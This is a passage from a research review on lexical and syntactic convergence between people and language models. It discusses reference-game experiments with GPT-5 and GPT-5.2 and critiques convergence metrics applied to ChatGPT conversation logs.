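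The comparison before and after promotion is the best evidence for an effect of power, because it follows the same people over time. The court data are easier to explain in other ways. A justice who disagrees with a lawyer probably asks harder questions, and a lawyer who answers them closely may echo the grammar of the questions without trying to please the justice.

It is also unclear how far the finding applies to terms. Function words carry little meaning, and speakers hardly notice using them, whereas adopting an opponent's term can concede a point. Branigan and colleagues mention adversaries who refuse to converge on "fetus" or "unborn child". A lawyer in such a dispute could match a justice's use of prepositions and still refuse to adopt the justice's term.

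Some measures of status also show little effect. In *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011) examined 215,000 Twitter conversations between 2,200 pairs of users and found almost no correlation between a user's influence on a partner's style and features such as the number of followers. They call these features rough proxies for status, and a large following does not give a user the kind of power over a particular person that a justice has over a lawyer.

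Social motives also don't explain why people converged more with computers than with people in the older experiments. People treat computers as social partners to some extent, and Nass and colleagues found that they avoid criticising a computer directly, but they have no obvious reason to want a computer's approval more than a person's. Branigan and colleagues therefore conclude that concern about being understood mattered more than social motives in those experiments.

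### Why fluent models may be different

Participants in the experiments of 2004 and 2006 had good reason to doubt that a computer could handle ordinary language. If that doubt made them adopt the computer's words, people should adopt fewer words from systems they consider fluent. Some newer studies suggest this is the case, although they measure different things.

Dunn and Cai (2025), in *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, studied unnecessary detail, such as saying "the blue square" when there is only one square on the screen. Participants described shapes to a "human" or "computer" partner that either always or never included such detail. In all three experiments, they included more of it when the partner did. Dunn and Cai report that the partner's perceived competence also affected this convergence. *A model of rational interlocutors*,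 which Cai co-wrote, says that convergence did not differ detectably between "human" and "computer" partners in any of the experiments. In one experiment, participants gave the "computer" more unnecessary detail whether or not it did so itself, possibly to help it.

Li (2025) studied sentence structure in spoken dialogue and found that people converged less with the same human confederate when they believed they were talking to an AI. This result is hard to explain by the simplest version of priming, in which the speaker's beliefs should make no difference. It also reverses the older pattern. Blevins's finding that users converge with one provider's chatbots at about the human rate is also consistent with a decline in convergence with machines, but it comes from comparing collections of text, not from changing what people believe. None of these studies repeats the choice between "bench" and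 "seat" with a partner that participants believe is a current language model, which would be the most direct test.

Wu and Cai explain the change in *A model of rational interlocutors* by what speakers believe about their partner. Their model includes the partner's identity, such as age and dialect, which determines what words and topics a speaker expects. It also separates two things that researchers often lump together as competence:

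- **Fidelity** is how reliably the partner connects words with meanings, both when speaking and when understanding. At a fidelity of 0.9, a speaker expects nine in ten of the partner's utterances to come out close to the usual form for what the partner means, and one in ten to come out as something unrelated.
- **Knowledge** is how likely the partner is to mean something that a well-informed person would mean. A nonsensical remark about drug interactions is more surprising from an experienced physician than from a first-year medical student.

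In the model, speakers choose their words by adding up two penalties, one for the risk that the partner will misunderstand and one for the effort or oddity of the wording. Each penalty is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the first is near zero for an expression that the partner is almost certain to understand.

Suppose a user normally says "cup" and a chatbot has been saying "mug". The user thinks that a basic chatbot has a 60 percent chance of understanding "cup" and a 95 percent chance of understanding "mug". The risk costs are then 0.51 and 0.05, so "mug" saves 0.46. If the less familiar word costs an extra 0.2 in effort, the user should still switch. With a fluent chatbot, the chances might be 98 and 99 percent. Switching would then save only 0.01, so the user should stay with "cup". (These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the model.)

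Wu and Cai illustrate the model with these settings:

| Partner | Fidelity | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Native adult | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Non-native adult | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Child | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Language model | 0.97 | 0.25 |

These values were chosen to represent common beliefs and were not measured. A "basic" computer from 2006 would have low fidelity, like the child, so people would have good reason to repeat its words. A current language model writes fluently, so its users would probably feel free to use their own words.

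Some evidence for the last row comes from Rao and colleagues, who recorded brain activity while people read sentences attributed to a language model or a person. When readers believed a model had written the sentences, implausible words produced a smaller response and grammatical errors produced a larger late response. Readers seem to have expected implausible words from a model, but not grammatical errors. Wu and Cai expect the low estimate of knowledge to become outdated as models improve, and they also plot a version with knowledge set to 0.93.

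The model assumes that a partner who speaks reliably also understands reliably. Wu and Cai acknowledge that this may not hold for machines, since people may expect a fluent system to mishear them. Users of such a voice assistant would still have reason to repeat its words. The model can also fit either more or less convergence on machines, depending on the fidelity researchers assign to them. Wu and Cai suggest fixing these values in advance by asking people to rate each kind of partner, which would make the predictions easier to refute.

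### What each explanation implies about influence

People may have less reason to help a fluent model understand them, but more reason to defer to it. Zhang and Nicol (2022) and Shen and Wang (2025) found that language learners in typed conversations converged more on native than on non-native partners. Audience design predicts the reverse, because a native speaker needs less help. The learners may have taken the native speaker as a guide to the right word, and users who think a chatbot writes better than they do might treat it the same way.

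People could therefore keep adopting models' words to the same extent while their reason changes from making allowances for the model to deferring to it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary how capable and how authoritative a model seems, then see which words people use with someone else. The experiments above measured word choice during an interaction, so this table's predictions about persistence are inferred from how each mechanism works.

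| | Priming | Audience design | Social motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persistence** | Fades after one exposure, but may last longer if the partner keeps repeating the word | Lasts while the speaker is addressing that partner or a similar one | Lasts while the speaker wants the partner's approval, or longer if the word comes to mark membership of a group |
| **Awareness** | Speakers usually do not notice | Speakers can choose the word deliberately, but need not | Speakers may flatter on purpose or converge without noticing |
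| **Partner status** | Makes no difference if the speaker pays equal attention | More convergence on partners who seem less able to understand | More convergence on partners who have power over the speaker or whose approval matters |
| **Influence** | The model changes which word comes to mind, without any judgement that the word is better | The user adapts to the model's supposed limits and may keep their own preference | The user defers to the model or identifies with it, so other habits and views might follow |

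## Whether people and language models form conceptual pacts

In the "bench" and "sofa" experiments, the computer followed a script, so participants could adopt its word but could not get it to adopt theirs. In a conceptual pact, each partner must be able to propose a term and accept the other's. Models that take images as well as text can play the reference game in either role, so researchers can now test whether a person and a model form a pact.

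### The tangram game with GPT-5

Jones and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's GPT-5 play a version of the tangram game. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), a team that also includes Jones, describe the experiment and compare it with a rival one in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (LVLMs are large vision-language models). Each pair was two people, two copies of the model, or one of each, and played 50 rounds in five blocks of ten. In each round, the director described one figure and the matcher picked one of ten without replying. Both then learned which figure the matcher had picked and whether it was right. The partners took turns as director.

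If partners settle on terms, their descriptions of a figure should share more and more words. The Jaccard index measures this as the number of different words that two descriptions have in common, divided by the number of different words in the two together:

*J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*

Leaving out words like "the" and "with", two comparisons come out like this:

- "The ice skater with two arms" and "the ice skater" share 2 of 4 words, so the overlap is 0.5.
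- "The ice skater" and "the dancer" share 0 of 3 words, so the overlap is 0.

Overlap between two people rose from about 0.23 in the first block to 0.43 in the last, while overlap between a person and GPT-5 reached only about 0.30. Pairs of people also became more accurate, as did pairs of models, which started badly but ended close to perfect and ahead of the people. Mixed pairs did poorly throughout. Zeng and Paige report that the models' messages did not get shorter, so their long descriptions might have prevented people from settling on terms with them.

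Jones and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. They told the model to write casually, keep its descriptions as short as possible and use only a word or two in later rounds. Its messages were then about as long as those in human pairs, and people could not reliably tell that their partner was a model. Mixed pairs still had lower accuracy and less overlap than pairs of people, while two copies of the model with the same instructions did very well on both measures.

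Length was therefore not the main obstacle. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to start with similar interpretations. If one copy of GPT-5 calls a figure "the dancer", the other copy probably sees a dancer in the same figure, but a person may see one in a different figure or in none of them. This is plausible, but the game also made such differences hard to resolve, because the matcher could only guess. In the original tangram game, a matcher who didn't see the dancer could ask whether the director meant the kneeling one.

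### The basket game

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let partners chat as much as they liked. The director saw 12 pictures of baskets in a target order, and the matcher had to find them among 18 and put them in that order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets and roles. The model was GPT-5.2, set to answer without extended reasoning.

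| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Change in accuracy per round | Words repeated from the previous round's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 points | More than half |
| Person | Model | 22 | −1.1 points (not reliable) | Few |
| Model | Person | 17 | −15.3 points | As many as in human pairs at first, then fewer |
| Model | Model | 18 | −5.3 points | At least 60% |

Pairs of people behaved as pairs had in the 1980s. They used fewer words each round, made fewer mistakes and came up with labels such as "scary rodent". Pairs of models used about three times as many words as pairs of people in the first round, and they used just as many in the last round as in the first. The model often added new details to a description that had already worked. As matcher, it tended to repeat the director's whole description where a person would have typed "ok".

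For the last column, Zeng and Li divide the number of shared words by the length of the newer description, so "the ice skater" after "the ice skater with two arms" scores 1, not 0.5. This suits entrainment because it does not penalise speakers for shortening their descriptions. But a director who repeats a 40-word caption in full also scores 1, and the models did roughly that. Because the roles never changed, the measure compares directors' descriptions with their own earlier ones, so it cannot be used to tell whether a term came from the matcher.

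The falling accuracy is not good evidence about pacts either, because GPT-5.2, as director, sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong one. In the first two rounds, one person asked questions about a basket that closely resembled another, mostly about the band around it, and found the right one both times. In the third round, the model described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead, an error that no agreement about words could have prevented.

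On a five-point scale, people rated human partners 4.6 or higher for adaptability and the model about 2.7. Some matchers asked the model to clarify its descriptions at first but later seemed to give up.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Two copies of GPT-5 got better at the tangram game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 got worse at the basket game. The games differed in their pictures, roles, models and instructions. To find out which differences mattered, Zeng and Paige's team ran 40 sessions of the basket game between copies of the same model, either GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5. Half the sessions used instructions like those in the first basket experiment, which asked the model to be "concise but informative". The other half used instructions like those in Jones's second experiment, which told the director to cut its descriptions to one or two words after a few rounds.

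With the general instruction, GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710, and these numbers fell only modestly over the five rounds. The explicit instruction cut the averages by 63 and 76 percent, respectively. Under that instruction, GPT-5.5 directors used 59 words to describe all 12 baskets in the first round and 33 in the last, with labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". By the end they were repeating their labels exactly, and accuracy was 97.5 percent. Brevity reduced accuracy more for GPT-5.2, which scored 92.5 percent in the last round.

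So the instructions explain why only some models shortened their descriptions. They don't explain the difference in accuracy, because accuracy was high in this experiment under both sets of instructions. A more likely cause is that the model could see the pictures from earlier rounds in this experiment but not in the first basket experiment. In the first one, it kept only the text of those rounds, on the reasoning that a person could no longer see the pictures either. But a person can remember what the picnic basket looked like, while the model had only the words. In the new experiment, the earlier pictures were also marked to show which choices had been right. This explanation remains a guess because the researchers changed several things at once.

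Zeng and colleagues conclude from the comparison of instructions that the models shortened their descriptions because they were told to be brief, whereas people do so because they know what they have already established with their partner. They acknowledge that the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, such as the reasoning that the model had to write out before each message. Another objection is that people save typing by writing "the rabbit", while a model loses nothing by writing 60 words. The model may be able to use a shared history but have no reason to.

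In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 in simulated games where it described pictures to another model. It produced four descriptions of each target, and training pushed it towards the shortest one that the listener had understood. The trained model then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 percent shorter while listeners' success rose by about 15 percent. With tangram figures, its messages became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. Training for success alone made messages longer over the game, and training for brevity alone made them harder to understand.

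A model can therefore learn to shorten its terms as a person becomes familiar with them, without being told to in each conversation. However, the model always gave the descriptions and the person could only click on a picture, so the person could accept or misunderstand the model's term but could not suggest a better one.

### What two copies of a model share before they talk

Two copies of GPT-5 may use the same words for a figure because they have agreed on them, or because both would have used those words anyway. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* uses the pseudo-pairs mentioned earlier to tell these two cases apart. Its data come from 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents playing a tangram game and 42 pairs of people in an existing collection of recordings.

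The researchers build a pseudo-pair by matching a round from one real pair with a round from another pair about the same figure. The two rounds must come at about the same point in their games and, where possible, have a similar number of turns and the same outcome. Both speakers have referred to the figure in their own games but never with each other, so any overlap that depends on what partners have worked out together should disappear.

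The researchers measure overlap as the share of turns that contain at least one expression both speakers have used. They count small variations, such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape", as the same expression if enough of their content words match, as measured by the Jaccard index.

Among people, about one in five turns in real pairs contained a shared expression, and the odds were nearly seven times higher than in pseudo-pairs, whose members had not played the game together. Among the agents, the average was 97.9 percent in real pairs and 98.2 percent in pseudo-pairs, so their overlap came largely from being the same model rather than from interacting.

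The agents also barely shortened their descriptions when they described a figure again. People used an average of 29 words the first time and 15 the second, while the agents used 72 and then 69. The agents had less chance to shorten their descriptions later, because their games ended as soon as one of them revealed a hidden label, but the difference was already clear at the second mention.

The 98 percent figures are weaker evidence than they look, however. An agent's turn was about eight times as long as a person's, and it counted if it contained a single shared expression. Almost any two long descriptions of the same figure would pass this test, so it can't show whether a partner made a difference. A finer measure of how much shared material a pair produced in each round showed a small gap between real and pseudo-pairs of agents in the middle of the game. Shared training explains most of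 the overlap, but the agents may have adopted a little of their partners' wording.

The first basket experiment offers another hint that copies of a model succeed because they are alike. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with a different company's model, accuracy was usually lower. With GPT-5.2 as director and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as matcher, accuracy was 25 percent in the first round, compared with 92 percent for two copies of GPT-5.2. They ran each of these combinations at most twice, so the exact figures are unreliable.

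Pseudo-pairs are less useful for conversations between a person and a model. Suppose a chatbot says "mug" to everyone, and Anna and Ben both switch from "cup" to "mug" while talking to it. If researchers compare Anna's words with what the chatbot said to Ben, they will find as much overlap as in her own conversation and wrongly conclude that she adopted nothing from the chatbot. Pseudo-pairs work as a baseline between people because each pair invents its own terms, but they fail when one partner uses the same terms with everyone. A better baseline is people who name the same objects without seeing the model's words, like the control group in the "sofa" experiment.

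### A game of meeting halfway

Reference games show which terms people end up with, but not how they adjust their approach to a partner. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, studied this with a word game that has no pictures. Two players each write down a word and reveal it at the same time. In each later round, they try to write the same word as each other without reusing any earlier word, until they match or reach 16 rounds. In one game, the person began with "sunshine" and the model with "cellar". They went through words including "stairs", "basement", "ladder" and "attic" before both wrote "door" in the seventh round.

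Twenty people played against other people and against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The experimenters told them each time whether their partner was a person or an AI, but this label was correct only half the time. They could therefore separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the label.

| Actual partner | Games analysed | Games that ended in a match | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
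| Person | 89 | 78% | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 139 | 72% | 8.4 |

Success rates did not differ reliably, but successful games took longer with the model. Players also chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when playing with the model than with a human. Cazalets and colleagues measured this with ConceptNet, a database of associations between concepts. They suggest that the model adapted to the player's word more than a person would, and that players noticed this and left the model to adapt to them.

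Telling players that their partner was an AI made no detectable difference, whereas people in the older experiments adopted more words from a partner because they believed it was a computer. But the players had a different goal, which was to guess what their partner would write next, and the partner's last few words are a better guide to that than being told the partner is an AI.

The change of strategy itself is less certain. When asked what their partner was doing, players did not give reliably different answers for human partners and the model. GPT-4o may also have picked words with fewer links in ConceptNet, which would lower the score even if players behaved the same way with both. The statistical tests treat hundreds of games as independent, although only 20 people played them. The game also cannot test whether people keep a partner's terms, because its rules forbid using a word twice.

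### Shared words without a pact

In a puzzle game, a person and a model could use the same phrase without having agreed on what it required. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A helper who could see the finished pattern told a worker which four of 24 pieces to place and where. Every puzzle used the same four pieces.

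One helper asked for "the cream piece with horizontal lines", and the model repeated the phrase and placed the piece. The helper then told it to turn the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the helper used the same phrase, the model repeated it again, and the helper had to give the same correction. The wording matched both times, but the model had kept only the name from the earlier puzzle. A human worker would probably also have remembered that the piece needed turning.

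People also adopted terms that the model had to use. The software gave each piece a number, which the model needed to move the piece and mentioned in its messages. Some helpers began typing the numbers in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". Poelitz and colleagues regard this as a kind of pact in which people adapted to the model's way of communicating, perhaps to make sure it understood. The case resembles the "sofa" experiment more than the tangram game. The numbers came from the software, so neither partner had proposed them as a way of seeing the piece, and the model kept adding full descriptions to them.

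In the opposite failure, a person proposes a term and the model does not accept it. In the first basket experiment, a human director described a basket as a rabbit looking into the camera. The model called it "front-facing" and asked whether it had little feet. The director adopted both details and by the fourth round had shortened the description to "the front facing rabbit with feet". The model replied that it had placed the front-facing rabbit with red eyes and little feet.

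Zeng and colleagues present this as a person trying to entrain with a partner that keeps bringing back old terms. However, the director had introduced the red eyes two rounds earlier. The model readily adopted that detail but kept using it after the director dropped it. If we only counted adopted words, the exchange would look like a success, because both partners borrowed from each other. But by shortening the description, the director was also proposing how little they now needed to say, and the model never accepted that proposal.

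Researchers who want to detect pacts would therefore have to record terms that one partner proposed and the other didn't adopt, as well as words that both used. For each term, they would need to know who introduced it, whether the other partner used it or acted on it correctly, and whether either of them went back to a longer description. An overlap score misses a term that a person offers three times and then abandons, yet that term shows which partner gave way. High overlap can also suggest a pact where there is none. Blevins (2026) found in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* that models in ChatGPT logs copy their users' style far more than people copy one another.

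## Who converges on whom within a conversation

Blevins compared models with their users using logs of ordinary chats, in which no experimenter set a task or chose anyone's words. Blevins scored the logs with turn-level convergence, the measure that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues applied to Wikipedia editors and Supreme Court lawyers. The measure suits the question of who converges on whom because it scores each partner separately, but it can also give a high score to partners who never adopted a word from each other.

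### One score for each direction

When B replies to a turn by A, B's convergence on A for a feature *t*, such as the noun "purchase", is:

*Conv(B → A, t) = P(B uses t | A just used t) − P(B uses t)*

A negative score means that B tends to avoid the feature after A has used it.

Most model turns in a chat both answer the user and get a reply from the user. Pairing each user turn with the model's reply gives a score for how much the model converges on the user, and pairing each model turn with the user's next message gives the user's score. Each score has its own pairs and usual rate, so one can be high while the other is near zero. The Jaccard index cannot separate the partners this way because A's overlap with B always equals B's overlap with A.

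A little algebra brings out a less obvious property of the score:

*Conv(B → A, t) = P(A does not use t) × [P(B uses t | A used it) − P(B uses t | A did not)]*

The term in brackets measures how strongly B responds to A's choice. The factor in front of it shrinks as A uses the feature more often. Suppose a model and a user are each 20 percentage points more likely to use a noun when the other has just used it. If the noun appears in 10 percent of the user's turns and 50 percent of the model's longer turns, the model scores 0.18 and the user 0.10. If the model said "mug" in every turn, users would score zero, even if all of them had stopped saying "cup".

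### A high score without any adoption

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 exchanges in which a model writes something and a user replies. Two hundred of them are about shopping. In these, the model often uses the word "purchase", and users include it in 30 percent of their replies whether or not the model has just used it. In the other 800, both sides rarely use the word, and the model's use of it again makes no difference to whether the user does.

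| Exchanges | Model says "purchase" | User says it after the model did | User says it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (200) | 150 | 45 of 150 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Other topics (800) | 50 | 1 of 50 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All (1,000) | 200 | 46 of 200 (23%) | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) |

Users' convergence is zero within each group because no one adopted the model's wording, but the pooled score is 0.23 minus 0.076, or about 0.15. When the model uses "purchase", the conversation is probably about shopping, and people who are shopping write "purchase" more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Computing the score separately for each topic would remove the effect, but only if the researcher can sort the exchanges by topic finely enough.

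Length can have a similar effect. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, point out that long turns tend to get long replies, and that a long reply is likelier to contain almost anything, including words whose second letter is "r". They reanalysed the Supreme Court and Wikipedia conversations with a measure called conditional mutual information:

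*I(O : R | L) = H(O | L) − H(O | R, L)*

Here *O* is whether the original turn contains the feature, *R* is whether the reply does, *L* is the length of the reply, and *H* is uncertainty. The result is how much knowing whether one turn contains the feature reduces uncertainty about whether the other does, once the length of the reply is known. In the court data, adjusting for length cut the score for articles by a factor of nearly five and for impersonal pronouns by nearly seven. When justices replied to lawyers, the adjusted score was almost zero for five of the eight classes of function words.

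Most of the difference between lawyers and justices also disappeared. Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, likewise found in two datasets that the effect of power on convergence vanished or reversed when they controlled for simple features such as length. This weakens the earlier evidence that people converge more on those with power over them. The lawyers may have matched the length of the justices' turns, and their use of articles and pronouns may have converged as a result.

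Gao and colleagues also devised a test for any association that remains after adjusting for length. They shuffled a speaker's replies within each conversation, so they no longer followed the turns they answered. If two people share words only because of their topic, shuffling should make little difference. In the court data, shuffling removed the remaining association, which suggests that speakers responded to each other turn by turn. In the Wikipedia data, the result was inconclusive.

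However, the test can miss entrainment that lasts. A user who picks up "mug" in the second turn and says it in every later one will match the model just as well after shuffling. The test would count this match as an effect of context, even though a conceptual pact should produce this kind of adoption.

### ChatGPT logs in eight languages

Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. Each sampled conversation had between two and ten pairs of turns. For comparison, she scored two English collections of conversations between people, one about daily life and one from a chat channel where volunteers help users of the Ubuntu operating system.

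| Convergence in English | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on its users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users on ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People discussing daily life | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| People asking for technical help | 0.104 | 0.022 |
| People giving technical help | 0.103 | 0.020 |

ChatGPT's score was about three times the users' for nouns and twice for function words. The users' scores were close to those of people talking to each other, except for negations such as "not". Users scored 0.081 on negations and ChatGPT scored 0.213, while neither collection of conversations between people showed a reliable effect.

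The model also scored higher on average in every other language. Its noun scores ranged from 0.360 in Turkish to 0.590 in Chinese, while users' scores were between 0.107 and 0.144.

Blevins then checked whether the scores changed as conversations went on. Of 32 trends (two speakers and two kinds of words in eight languages), 10 were statistically significant, some toward more convergence and others toward less. On function words, both sides converged more over time in Russian and less in Portuguese.

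### What could explain the noun gap

Nouns are closest to what this report means by entrainment, and they show the largest gap. Blevins tried to count only nouns that speakers had a real choice about, by keeping those with at least one synonym in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The 100 most frequent of these made the final list. But the English list includes "function", "file", "student" and "customer", and a programmer and a model discussing a function have no practical alternative to the word. The Chinese list includes the words for "December", "diabetes" and "hair dryer". Such nouns mostly indicate what a conversation is about, as "purchase" did in the shopping example.

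Topic affects both partners, so it cannot produce the gap by itself, but it can in combination with length. Suppose one chat in ten is about business. In those chats, "customer" makes up 1 percent of everyone's words, and in all others it never appears. Let each user message have 18 words and each model reply 271, the median lengths (in tokens) of a sample of WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. If both sides choose their words without any regard for the other's:

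- A user message about business contains "customer" 17 percent of the time, and the user's convergence is 0.17 minus 0.017, or about 0.15.
- A model reply about business contains it 93 percent of the time, and the model's convergence is 0.93 minus 0.093, or about 0.84.

This gap is larger than the one Blevins found, and it arises without either side adopting the other's words. In real chats, the difference in length is smaller, partly because some users paste in long documents, which makes the average user message in that sample almost as long as the average reply. The calculation shows that topic and length could produce the whole noun gap, but not that they did.

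The similarity between users' scores and those of people talking to each other is also hard to interpret. The English ChatGPT conversations cover far more topics than the technical support ones and are about ten times as long, though the average number of turns is the same. If topic contributes more to the users' scores, users may be adopting fewer words from ChatGPT than people adopt from one another, despite the similar scores.

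The formula also doesn't account for who used a word first. Suppose a user writes "couch", the model repeats it, and the user writes "couch" again. The user's second "couch" counts towards convergence on the model, even though the user introduced the word. The more a model copies its users, the more often this can happen. To measure entrainment, researchers would have to count only words that the model introduced, and preferably only those that replaced a word the user had been using.

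Blevins's conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Later training can change how much a model copies, so the scores may not apply to current models.

### Giving a model and a person the same turn to answer

One way to control for topic is to compare a model's reply with a person's reply to the same message. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, did this with film scripts, radio interviews and written dialogues about daily life. They gave a model at least the first five turns of a conversation, had it continue as one of the two speakers, and compared its replies with what that speaker had actually said. They tested eight sizes of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, each as a base model and as a version further trained to follow instructions. With three datasets, this made 48 combinations of model and dataset.

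In 79 percent of the combinations, the model's replies repeated a larger share of words from the previous turn than the original speaker's replies did. Models exceeded people less often on other features. They repeated more proper nouns in 35 percent of the combinations and more function words in 10 to 56 percent, depending on the class of function word.

Base models generally converged more than the versions trained to follow instructions, which are closer to the chatbots people use. Some instruction-trained Gemma models matched their partner's function words less than people did. But instruction-trained models repeated names from the previous turn more than people did.

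Blevins and colleagues also found that some of the apparent imitation came from how often a model uses certain words anyway. The largest Llama base model used fewer quantifiers, such as "some", than people did, by a similar margin whether or not the previous turn contained one. Most turns contain no quantifier, so a model that seldom uses quantifiers will match most turns without adapting to its partner. The instruction-trained Gemma models, by contrast, used so many conjunctions that they matched their partners less.

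The evidence that models imitate too much is therefore weaker for chatbots than for base models. It also comes from models continuing someone else's small talk rather than answering a user's request. A model asked to fix a function will naturally repeat the function's name.

Two further studies let models talk to each other and compared them with people in Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls between strangers. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) had four models generate similar calls and scored adjacent turns for shared words and sentence structures. The table gives scores for the first five and last five pairs of turns analysed, and includes only one of the two versions of GPT-4 and of Claude.

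| Speakers | Words per turn | Sentence structure | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 0.16, then 0.14 | 0.03, then 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 0.28, then 0.33 | 0.08, then 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 84 | 0.36, then 0.40 | 0.04, then 0.04 |
| Vicuna | 17 | 0.14, then 0.15 | 0.05, then 0.04 |
| Wayfarer | 19 | 0.18, then 0.17 | 0.03, then 0.02 |

Mayor and colleagues conclude that the models' convergence is exaggerated, and they link it to a preference for agreement. In this version, GPT-4 began 24 percent of its turns with "absolutely". But the two models with far higher scores for sentence structure also wrote turns several times as long as people's, while Vicuna and Wayfarer wrote turns of nearly human length and had nearly human scores. Length may explain much of the difference. (Vicuna and Wayfarer also wrote each call in one go instead of turn by turn, which could matter too.)

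Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, kept turns close to telephone length. They gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different styles and had them discuss what makes a day a good day. For each sentence structure in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half, and compared this with the first half of an unrelated conversation on the same topic. For a structure of average frequency, being in the same conversation raised the odds of a match by about 22 percent for GPT-4o and 26 percent for people. With topic and length better controlled, GPT-4o adapted its grammar about as much as people did, though models might still adapt their word choice more than people do.

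### Whether convergence grows or fades

Researchers have also disagreed about what happens during a chat. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) studied 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o. They compared the rates of ten kinds of function words in each turn with the rates in the partner's previous turn and in a random turn from another chat. The difference between the two similarities shows how much a speaker matches this partner in particular.

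The difference was 0.068 for the model and 0.037 for users, on a scale where identical rates score 1. The model's lead is close to the one Blevins found for function words, even though Chen and colleagues used rates, which depend less directly on length. GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply, with a difference of 0.171, then stayed at a lower, steady level. Users moved closer to the model by about 0.004 per turn.

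The users' increase came only from pronouns such as "I" and "you". Chen and colleagues suggest that users may be changing how they present themselves, but the change is small, and similarity rose in barely half of the chats. The increase was absent from conversations about code and clearest in a mixed group that included translation, casual conversation and role-play. As a role-play develops, both sides may write more dialogue, which is full of "I" and "you". The random turns came from chats on any topic, so comparing against them would not remove this effect.

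Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, found that adjacent turns became less similar as conversations went on. They compared 15,881 English ChatGPT conversations from WildChat with 10,784 conversations between people. Their score averages four kinds of similarity: shared vocabulary (the Jaccard index), the overall rate of function words, the rate of markers such as thanks and hedges, and how positive or negative the turns are. In both collections, the score fell steeply at the start. It then levelled off between people but kept falling in chats with ChatGPT, more for the model's replies than for the users'.

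| | What the score subtracts | Change over the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Blevins | The speaker's own usual rate | No consistent trend |
| Chen and colleagues | Similarity to a random turn from another chat | Users rise slightly on "I" and "you"; the model is steady after its first reply |
| Mitiaeva and Xiao | Nothing | Falls, especially for the model |

All three studies used WildChat, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the scores they used. Suppose a user's message has 20 different words, and the model's reply has 200, including all 20. The model has repeated every word it could, but the Jaccard index is only 20 divided by 200, or 0.1. If the user's next message has 5 different words and the reply again has 200, the index cannot exceed 0.025. Follow-up questions are often shorter than the request that opens a chat, so the score could fall without any change in how readily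 the model adopts the user's words. Mitiaeva and Xiao controlled for length when they tested which features of a turn predict similarity in the next one, but that test does not address the decline.

Chen and colleagues also found that the model's trend was reliably negative when they included the first reply, but that there was no trend when they left it out. The effect of the first reply may account for part of the early drop that Mitiaeva and Xiao found.

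Their average also combines measures that followed different patterns. On shared vocabulary alone, the second speaker's overlap with the first in human pairs declined more consistently than ChatGPT's overlap with users, and users' overlap with ChatGPT rose very slightly. The overall contrast between people and ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence about who adopts whose words.

Blevins's flat scores are compatible with the users' growing similarity in pronouns. A user who picks up new words from the model at a constant rate will share more and more vocabulary with it, while the score per turn stays the same. Results can also depend on which aspect of language researchers measure. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* (2026), which covers 148,484 chats from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that meaning converged in about 77 percent of cases but wording diverged in about 57 percent.

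Studies of the same telephone calls can reach opposite results. Kandra and colleagues found that callers adapted to each other's sentence structures, but Chen and colleagues found that callers' function words were less similar to their partner's than to those of a random person in another call. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because partners take on different roles, with one telling a story while the other listens.

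### Why moving more does not settle who influences whom

Blevins and Chen used scores with different weaknesses, and both found that the model adapted its function words about twice as much as its users did. These older ChatGPT models therefore probably adapted more than their users within a conversation, although how much more is uncertain for nouns. Adapting more does not necessarily mean cooperating better, since GPT-5 and its users failed to settle on shared terms in the reference games.

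Users influence the model, in a minimal sense, whenever it repeats a word of theirs that it would not otherwise have used. That influence normally ends with the conversation, but a user may go on using a word picked up from the model.

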